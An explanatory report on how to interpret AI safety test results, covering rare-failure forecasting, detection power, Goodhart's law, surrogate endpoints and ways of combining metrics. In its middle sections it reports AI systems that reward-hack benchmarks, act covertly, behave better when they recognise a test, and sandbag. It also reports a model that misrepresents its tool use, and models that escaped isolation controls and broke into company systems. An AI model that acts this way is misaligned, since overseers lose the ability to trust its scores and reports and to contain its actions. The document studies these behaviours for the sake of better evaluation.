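A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is usually wrong, but finds the calculation useful because a company's claim is overoptimistic if its mileage is too low to support it even under ideal conditions. The contributor also objects that the RAND method is based only on a car's mileage and leaves out everything else known about the car. Developers take many precautions before road testing begins, so it would be more realistic to ask how much the test miles add to the confidence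 developers already have.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Testers can learn more from a clean test if they estimate how likely the model is to fail on each prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in a much larger deployment. For each prompt, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. If a prompt produces that behaviour once in 1,000 responses, a test that samples one response will probably miss it, but the elicitation probability still shows some risk.

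The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to shares too small for the test to contain, such as one prompt in 100,000.

If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same fraction, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose p is 0.1% for 100 prompts and 1% for 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 3 to 2, so the fraction is 2/3. The forecast for −log₁₀ p is 1.33 at 10,000 prompts, which makes p 4.6%, and 0.89 at 100,000, which makes p 13%.

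Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

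Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and looked for a key word from the instructions. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, and the forecasts were right three times out of four about whether any prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

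The forecast assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that the line stays straight beyond the test data. Attackers who change their prompts after each refusal violate the first assumption. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined the second with real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

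Such a forecast can fail if the test doesn't contain the riskiest kinds of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably include none of them, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. The forecast is then based only on ordinary prompts. No forecasting method can correct this if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts doesn't help predict its behaviour on the rare ones.

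The eleven models come from only two families, and an offensive first word is a narrow measure of harm. Still, the forecasts erred in the dangerous direction, and the prompts came from real users, whereas Jones and colleagues had a language model write theirs. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecasts more accurate. This training cut the squared error on the real prompts by a factor of 3.2, but they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

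#### Making rare failures common and correcting for it

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to make failures more frequent in the test and then adjust for the increase. They change the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample responses from it, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model is to produce it.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response to a request once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in ten. About 50 of 500 responses from the unsafe version will be harmful. If each of those harmful responses is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original model, each counts as 0.001 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 responses, or one in 10,000. If the 500 responses were sampled directly from the original model, they would usually include no failures.

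In the experiments, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It requires access to the model's internals, so most outsiders can't use it on commercial models. Any mistakes the judge makes also affect the method's estimates. The researchers tested it on single messages to models that don't reason before they answer.

They also used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen prompts. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to the test and 70% to a simulated deployment, and the predictions were accurate. But if they assigned each paraphrase separately, as their description suggests, most of the prompts in the simulated deployment were rewordings of requests in the test. Predicting how a model will respond to a reworded request is much easier than predicting how it will respond to a new kind of request.

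When an output is as rare as one in a billion, its estimated probability can depend heavily on the method used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often a model's most likely next word is a particular rare one. Methods that search for prompts producing the word often find none and estimate the probability as exactly zero, though it is actually higher. Another method avoids these zero estimates but tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier steps, much as a one-in-a-billion chance is nine one-in-ten chances in a row. It was usually less biased, but they tested it only on tiny models with up to four layers. They suggest that auditors worried about a catastrophe may prefer the method that overestimates.

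### Would the test have found the fault?

An evaluator may instead want to know whether a system has a hidden fault, which a low failure rate doesn't rule out. Suppose a coding assistant inserts a security hole whenever a program mentions a certain company. It could pass a thousand ordinary coding tasks if none of them mentioned the company. The rule of three would still correctly bound its failure rate on ordinary tasks.

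How much a test with few or no failures rules out depends on its detection power, the chance that it raises an alarm if the fault is present. Suppose 5% of systems have such a fault and sound systems never trigger an alarm. Then 50 out of 1,000 systems are faulty.

| Detection power | Faulty systems caught | Systems that pass | Faulty systems among those that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
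| 50% | 25 | 975 | 25 (2.6%) |
| 90% | 45 | 955 | 5 (0.5%) |

If f is the probability of a fault before the test and d is the detection power, the probability after a clean result is

f(1 − d) / (f(1 − d) + 1 − f).

A clean result from the weaker test only about halves the probability of a fault, while a clean result from the stronger test cuts it to about a tenth. Running either test longer helps only if the extra tasks have some chance of triggering the fault.

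The probability of a fault before testing also matters. If half of all systems were faulty, 9.1% of those that passed the stronger test would still have the fault. Two evaluators who agree on how well a test detects a fault can therefore still disagree about how likely the system is to have it, because one trusted the developer more beforehand.

Testers can estimate detection power by planting faults in some systems and asking colleagues to find them. A precise estimate takes many trials. If the colleagues find nine of ten planted faults, the true detection power could plausibly be as low as 61%, and a clean result would then leave a 2% chance of a fault instead of 0.5%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

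Tests of dangerous capabilities have the same problem, since a model may fail a task because the testers didn't bring out its full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt, so the 5% was far below the limit of the model's ability.

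Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show what a model can do but can't set an upper limit on it, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out all of the model's abilities. This means d in the formula is unknown. A test that finds no dangerous capability still makes one less likely, provided the test had some chance of finding it, but nobody can say by how much. A model that recognises the test and hides its ability would lower d further.

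They are more optimistic about misuse by people, because testers then need to find only what attackers could find, not everything the model can do. Testers can also have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, provided that nobody steals it. These advantages may let testers outdo an amateur, but it is much harder to be confident that they have outdone a government with a large budget.

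### Random sampling or a search for the worst case?

When failures are rare, testers can search for prompts that break the model instead of sampling prompts at random. They rewrite each prompt repeatedly and keep the changes that bring the model closer to failure. With the same effort, a good search will usually find far more failures than random sampling. Even one failure found this way proves that the failure is possible, even if a thousand random samples produced none.

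The failure rate from a search doesn't estimate how often a model fails in deployment, because the testers chose the prompts for their ability to cause failures. Suppose a search finds a working attack for 80 of 100 harmful goals. With a larger budget, it might have found attacks for 95 on the same model. Some of the successful prompts may be strings of characters that no user would type. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

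To turn the 80% into a deployment rate, the company would need to know how many people will run such a search. If one request in 10,000 comes from someone who does, and the assistant fails on 0.01% of all other requests, the overall rate is about

0.0001 × 0.80 + 0.9999 × 0.0001 = 0.00018, or 0.018%.

Attackers would then cause nearly half of all failures. If ten times as many people attacked the assistant, the overall rate would rise to about 0.09%, even though neither test result had changed. Importance sampling avoids this problem because, unlike an ordinary search, it records how much more likely it made each harmful response, so testers can correct for the increase.

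The rule of three also doesn't apply to a search that finds nothing. A thousand failed attacks that all start from the same prompt may fail for the same reason, so they don't show that fewer than 0.3% of attacks would succeed. How much they do show depends on the search's power to detect weaknesses, which testers can check by running the same search on a model with known weaknesses.

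## Does a good test result carry over to real use?

The company's 1,000 refusals in a row put an upper bound of 0.3% on its assistant's failure rate, but only for requests like those in the test. Customers could still see far more failures. The company may have tuned the assistant to the test, the assistant may behave better when it recognises a test, or the score may have had little to do with harm. A longer test wouldn't fix any of these problems.

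### When the score becomes the target

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A score can diverge in several ways from the property it is supposed to measure, and some of these do much more damage than others.

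Selecting on a noisy score is fairly mild. Suppose the company trains 20 versions of its assistant, tests each on 200 harmful requests and releases the one that refuses most often. The true refusal rates average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Chance adds an error to each score, also with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which is realistic for 200 requests. The winning version probably has a good refusal rate and also had some luck. If T is a version's true rate and X its score, and both follow bell curves, the expected value of T is

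mean + r × (X − mean), where r = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of the error).

With r = 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, only half of the winner's lead over the average is real, on average. The best of 20 scores will average about 95.3%, but that version's true rate will average 92.6%. Choosing from 100 versions would raise the average winning score to 97.1% and the average true rate to 93.5%. The company still gets a better assistant by choosing from more versions, but the winning score overstates the true rate by more.

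The company can correct this by testing the winner on 200 new requests, because luck on the old ones won't carry over. But a retest with the same judge won't remove errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge wrongly counts an apologetic tone as a refusal, the company will tend to select apologetic versions, and they will score well every time it uses that judge.

Raising the score without changing the property it is meant to measure does more damage than selection, which at least tends to pick a better assistant. Suppose the company trains its assistant on the 200 test requests until it refuses all of them. The score is now 100%, but the assistant may treat other harmful requests exactly as before. The score used to be informative because whatever made an assistant cautious in the test also made it cautious with customers. Training on the test items can raise the score without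 making the assistant any more cautious with customers.

Developers can tune a system to a test without meaning to. If they keep every training change that raises the score, they will eventually keep some that improve results only on the test.

#### The Berkeley audit

AI agents can also raise their own scores by finding ways to get marks without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to look for ways to do this in eight widely used agent benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. On the other two, GAIA and OSWorld, it scored about 98% and 73%.

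The team followed this up with a larger audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They examined ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine, again without solving any tasks. They found 219 separate flaws. On four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, they reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to less than 10%, and after at most three rounds of repairs their tool could no longer exploit two of the four. These results depend on how well the audit detects flaws, and another tool might still find some that it missed.

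The researchers built their agent to cheat, so its scores don't show that the models on public leaderboards cheated. But some models have cheated without being told to. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on the software benchmark SWE-bench. It had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from existing fixes, and without them its score would have been about 61%. They also cite METR's finding that two older models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hacked the scoring in more than 30% of test runs.

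These benchmarks measure what agents can do, so the audit isn't direct evidence against any safety score. Reward hacking may make an agent look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous capabilities, or safer than it is in a test of whether it can finish its work without breaking rules.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It distorts a score only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose an assistant fails on 5% of requests that it takes to be real and on 0.5% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of test requests, its measured failure rate is

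0.90 × 0.5% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.95%.

If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, its failure rate with customers is

0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%.

Customers would see about five times as many failures as the test predicted, even if the testers had sampled perfectly representative requests and graded every reply correctly.

#### The Apollo–OpenAI study

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly doing a task badly. They taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, a set of principles against such behaviour and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. In the tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from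 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

But mentions of a possible test also became more common in the trained models' written reasoning, so awareness of being tested could have caused some of the improvement. To check, the researchers altered the reasoning to treat the situation either as a test or as real, and then let the model continue. Models acted covertly less often when the reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it treated it as real. The researchers concluded that they couldn't rule out awareness of being tested as a partial explanation for the drop in covert actions.

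This is stronger evidence than a correlation between awareness and good behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. It still doesn't show how much of the fall in covert action came from awareness. Suppose the trained o3 still acted covertly 13% of the time when it took a situation to be real, and never when it took it to be a test. It would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to bring the overall rate down to 0.4%. That is a high rate, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

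#### How often models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They asked separate copies of the model to classify complete records of its behaviour as tests or real use. They also searched its reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how it is overseen or scored.

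| Setting | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use, built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 could therefore recognise almost every test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning in only about a quarter of the scheming tests. How often it was aware of being tested during those tests probably lies between the two figures, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, or may think about it without writing it down.

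The classifier seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Real conversations lack most of these cues, which helps explain why simulated conversations produced rates so similar to those in real use. These findings cover one model from one developer, and OpenAI employees ran the study.

#### Anthropic's risk report

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and it acknowledges that its methods of measuring this awareness are imperfect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A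 model could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, because someone told it to or to improve its chances of release.

Recent Anthropic system cards describe efforts to make tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts and running them on realistic infrastructure. Anthropic also wants evidence that would remain valid even if models recognised every test, such as evidence from monitoring after release.

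If a model mentions testing less often when a test is made more realistic, either the test has become more convincing or the model is voicing its suspicions less. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog similarly chose their main case studies from transcripts in which the model never said it was in a test, but they regard this criterion as far from sufficient. They also ask whether a similar situation could plausibly come up in real use. Misbehaviour in a scenario that would never occur outside the laboratory is weak evidence about risk to customers, even if the model took it to be real.

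### When nobody has tied the score to the outcome

A score can fail to predict harm even if nobody has gamed it and the model hasn't recognised the test. Medical researchers know this problem from surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about, usually because they are quicker to observe. For instance, doctors might measure blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a stroke.

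#### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress the extra beats, so it was reasonable to expect them to save lives. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. The main trial took only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, so they had good results on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats, before the main trial began.

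The researchers assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* estimates that patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of death of those on the placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5), and 3.6 times the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat. The researchers stopped giving the two drugs and compared a third with a placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they ended that trial in 1992 because deaths rose again.

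If the researchers had counted only extra heartbeats, they would have judged the drugs a success. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later made the opposite mistake by applying the trial's result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. A bad test result can also mislead people who apply it to cases unlike those tested.

#### Prentice's conditions

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a trial. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. His conditions are usually given as four:

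1. The treatment changes S.
2. The treatment changes T.
3. S is related to T.
4. Among patients with the same S, T doesn't depend on the treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth condition means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. To see why it matters, suppose that 5% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. A drug reduces the share of patients with frequent beats from 80% to 10%. If the fourth condition holds, the death rates are

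- without the drug: 0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 2% = 4.4%
- with the drug: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 2% = 2.3%

In the real trial, the drugs suppressed the extra beats, but deaths more than doubled. The drugs must therefore have been killing patients in some way that the count of extra beats didn't measure. The surrogate met the third condition, since extra beats are associated with a higher risk of death, but a correlation between a surrogate and an outcome doesn't guarantee that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome.

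Training an assistant to refuse every message about suicide could raise its refusal rate and still increase harm, even if assistants that refuse more harmful requests have generally caused less harm. People in crisis would get no help, and the refusal rate doesn't measure that effect.

Prentice's fourth condition is hard to verify. Researchers have to measure the true outcome to check it, and by then they no longer need the surrogate for that treatment. A small trial can also miss a violation. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another that acts differently. Similarly, a refusal rate might predict the benefit of a new filter but not of new training.

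Statisticians therefore often compare many trials to see whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. AI researchers could do the same with a series of model releases.

#### Disengagement and crash reports

Data from real use don't automatically solve the problem, because people may have collected them for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) examines this in automated driving. Companies testing such cars in California have had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. These reports are compliance data, though people may be tempted to use them to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

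California's Department of Motor Vehicles says the reports aren't meant for comparing companies. Each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so omitted variables such as road type can distort comparisons, as they did for Autopilot. Lin and colleagues add that the reports left out testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states, and that California has since changed what companies must report.

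A disengagement is also a poor surrogate for a crash, because the driver may prevent a crash by taking over. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they step in. In this severe case of Goodhart's law, the score would improve while the cars became more dangerous.

Federal rules in the United States require companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems. These reports record an outcome that people care about, but the first reports may be incomplete, several may describe the same crash, and some companies learn of crashes more easily than others. The reports also omit the distance driven. If one fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 5 in 1 million, the second has fewer crashes but two and a half times the crash rate.

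| Source | What it records | What it can't show by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California disengagement reports | Disengagements and test mileage | Which company's system is safer |
| Federal crash reports | Crashes that meet the reporting rules | Risk per mile |
| Studies that match crashes to mileage | Crash rates against a human benchmark | Safety outside the places and conditions studied |

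Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", to be settled before anyone interprets the data. It would state which capability is being evaluated, how much use to count failures over, which conditions the claim covers, how people record events, and who controls the data and chooses the comparison. The paper reports no crash rates and doesn't try the contract on a real dispute, so it argues for asking these questions but doesn't show that asking them leads to better decisions.

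Control of the data is especially awkward because usually only the operator knows how much people used a system and what happened before each failure, and the operator has a stake in the result. Lin and colleagues still want operators involved, because good comparisons are often impossible without them, but they ask for open methods and for independent researchers to repeat the work where possible.

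### Do AI safety scores predict behaviour in use?

The best evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's private usage data. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model counted how often the replies showed each kind of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

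They compared these forecasts with ones from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI reports results on these prompts in its system cards, so those results are the closest thing in the study to an ordinary safety score. The comparison covered only the 13 cases in which the frequency of a type of forbidden content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Forecasts from the simulated conversations got the direction of the change right in 12 cases (92%), and forecasts from the challenging prompts got it right in 7 (54%).

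Seven out of 13 is about what a coin toss would achieve, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such scores. But with so few cases, the 95% interval around 54% runs from roughly 25% to 81%, so the challenging prompts could be fairly useful or actively misleading. OpenAI also chose these prompts because they were difficult, and prompts that expose weaknesses well may not show how often problems occur in everyday use.

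The simulation did less well at predicting the rates themselves. Across three releases, its forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast can get a high correlation just by reflecting that some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had committed in advance to a harder comparison, with a baseline that assumed every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Its errors were smaller than the baseline's in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

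The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live product.

Differences between the tested product and the live one can also persist unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers that the company hadn't spotted earlier. During that gap, a test with the classifier working properly would have overstated the live product's protection.

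Outsiders can try a weaker version of the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave more. That is better than guessing, but a buyer who relied on them to choose between two models would still be wrong about one time in three.

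All these results concern misbehaviour that a grader model can detect in a reply. The study doesn't measure whether anyone came to harm, and it leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation, like any test of limited size, can miss very rare failures. No published study appears to have checked AI safety scores against confirmed harm, as the heart trial did for extra heartbeats.

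#### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained to work alone for long periods showed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and later restored limited access with more monitoring. It says that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use, which would be good evidence that those tests predict how the model behaves in use. But it gives no figures, and it changed the training and the monitoring at about the same time, so readers can't tell how much the tests contributed.

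OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of models' earlier safety scores with this incident or with the year's other incidents involving laboratories' agents.

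GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. Before the incident, OpenAI had reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself, and that it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. In hindsight, the first finding looks too reassuring and the second looks like a warning.

That reading is weak evidence about either test. A different model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. The agents also shared discoveries with one another, so even an accurate test of one agent might have given little idea of what a large group could do. Anyone who looks through a long system card after an incident will probably find a sentence that seems to have predicted it. A fair check would need forecasts written before release for many models, including those that never caused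 an incident.

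## How should several metrics be combined?

Anyone deciding whether to release or buy a model with mixed results, like those in the GPT-5.6 system card, has to weigh the results against each other. They can do this by impression or by a fixed rule, and the rule they choose can change which system looks safer.

### Two systems under different rules

Suppose testers score two new systems, A and B, from 0 to 100 on three metrics.

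| Metric | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless requests answered | 60 | 90 |
| Truthful answers | 70 | 70 |

This table is a profile, a list of separate scores. It doesn't rank the systems, so each reader can decide how much of one score to give up for another. A bank worried about phishing would look at the first row, while a hospital would worry that system A refuses 40% of harmless questions. A profile also helps developers who want to know what to fix. If the table had thirty rows instead of three, though, most readers would look at only a few, and the developer could choose which ones to put in the headline.

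The other rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | Better system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average with equal weights | 75 | 80 | B |
| Average with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 | 83 | 80 | A |
| Geometric mean | 73.6 | 79.6 | B |
| Worst-case score | 60 | 70 | B |
| Minimum of 85 on refusing harmful requests | Passes | Fails | A |
| Pareto comparison | Ahead on one metric | Ahead on one metric | Neither |

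**Weighted average.** Testers multiply each score by its weight and add the results. A gain on one metric can offset any loss on another, at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, one point on refusing harmful requests counts as much as three points on answering harmless ones. A leads by 15 points on the first metric and B by 30 on the second, so A scores higher overall whenever the first weight is more than twice the second. This rule suits routine choices between similar versions of a system, if the company can estimate how much harm each kind of failure does.

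Averaging metrics works badly for rare, severe harms. A system that refuses 99% of requests for weapons instructions fails ten times as often as one that refuses 99.9%. But their refusal scores differ by only 0.9 points, so in an equally weighted average, a one-point gain in truthfulness would more than offset the difference.

The **geometric mean** is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. A system can make up for halving one score by doubling another, but it can't make up for a zero. A system that refused everything would score 100 and 0 on the first two metrics. The ordinary average of those two scores is 50, but their geometric mean is 0. This method suits a ranking in which every metric is essential but moderate weaknesses are tolerable. But the result depends on whether testers count successes or failures. A's failure rates are 5, 40 and 30, and B's are 20, 10 and 30.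 Both sets have a geometric mean of 18.2, so B's lead disappears when testers count failures.

A **worst-case score** is the lowest score on any metric, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for it. This suits a system under attack, because an attacker who can choose among ten kinds of harmful request will choose the one the system handles worst. It works less well for metrics that measure different things, since answering 60% of harmless requests isn't obviously worse than being truthful 70% of the time. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to understate the system's true worst performance. If a system refuses 90% of harmful requests in each of ten categories, and testers send 100 requests per category, its lowest score will average about 85%.

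**A minimum for each risk** means that a system has to reach a threshold on every metric that has one. A high score on one metric can't make up for a shortfall on another, and a system gets no credit for exceeding a threshold. This suits release decisions, partly because the company can decide to release nothing. If it requires 85 on harmful requests and 65 on harmless ones, both A and B fail. The company also has to allow for chance. In a test of 200 harmful requests, a system that truly refuses 85% will reach a threshold of 85% about half the time. To let such a system through no more than 5% of the time, the company would have to require about 90%.

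In a **Pareto comparison**, one system beats another only if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The result is hard to dispute because the rule needs no weights and doesn't let a gain on one metric offset a loss on another. The rule is useful for shortlisting. If a third system scored 96, 75 and 70, anyone who cared only about these metrics would have no reason to choose A over it, but B would stay on the list. The rule settles fewer comparisons as testers add metrics. If each metric were equally likely to favour either system, independently of the others, one system would beat the other 25% of the time with three metrics and 0.2% of the time with ten.

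A company can use several of these rules in turn. It could reject systems that fall below a minimum score, drop any that another system beats on every metric, and use a weighted average to choose among the rest.

### Where do the weights come from?

Giving every metric equal weight is still a choice that needs justifying. One approach is to base the weights on how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does, but Yu and colleagues found little to help with judging harm. Of the 36 safety benchmarks in their review that grade severity, only 14 gave a principled basis for the grades, such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The others relied on their creators' judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason.

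Testers can also change the weights by accident. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that an unweighted average gives extra weight to any behaviour that several similar benchmarks measure. Suppose a suite has four tests of refusing harmful requests, one of answering harmless requests and one of truthfulness. If A scores 95 on each refusal test and B scores 80, the average of all six results is 85 for A and 80 for B. A now wins under equal weights, although neither system has changed. Averaging the four refusal tests into one score first would put B ahead again, by 80 to 75.

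Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators justify their weights and check whether a new benchmark measures anything the suite doesn't already cover. Evaluators can also report how much the weights can change before the ranking changes. If w is the weight on refusing harmful requests, and the other two metrics share the rest equally, A scores 65 + 30w and B scores 80. The ranking changes at w = 0.5. Two people who prefer weights of 0.2 and 0.4 would both choose B, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

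### HELM and ranking by wins

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) was an early attempt to measure more than accuracy, including properties such as fairness, robustness and efficiency, across a wide range of tasks. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) analysed a version that covered 67 models and ranked them separately for accuracy, fairness and robustness. HELM has since branched into more specialised leaderboards, including HELM Safety, which supplied the data for the HarmBench audit.

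Within each of those rankings, HELM ordered models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against every other model across all tasks. A win by one point counts the same as a win by fifty, so testers don't have to assume that a point on one task is worth a point on another. However, a model's place can depend on which other models are in the ranking.

Zhang and Hardt show this with three models and nine tasks. Call the models X, Y and Z, and the newcomer N.

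| Number of tasks | Order, best first | Order after N joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, N, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, N, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, N |

At first X and Y tie with ten wins each, and Z has seven. Adding N puts Y ahead of X by 19 wins to 16, because Y beats N on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six. Y moves ahead even though the order of X, Y and Z on each task stays the same. (The paper prints 17 wins for X, but its rankings give 16.)

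The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that elections have a problem of this kind, and Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tasks, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each task can meet all four of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the result.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
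- The order of two models depends only on how they compare with each other on each task.
- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.

Mean win rate violates the third condition. An average of raw scores satisfies it, because adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But the average can violate the condition if testers first rescale each metric by the spread of all the models' scores.

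#### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Averages of raw scores can also be unstable when a task's answer key contains errors. Zhang and Hardt simulated this by replacing part of a key with random answers, which pulls the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their expected order. This has the same effect on the average as giving the task less weight. In the example of A and B, shrinking B's 30-point lead on harmless requests to 12 points would put A ahead.

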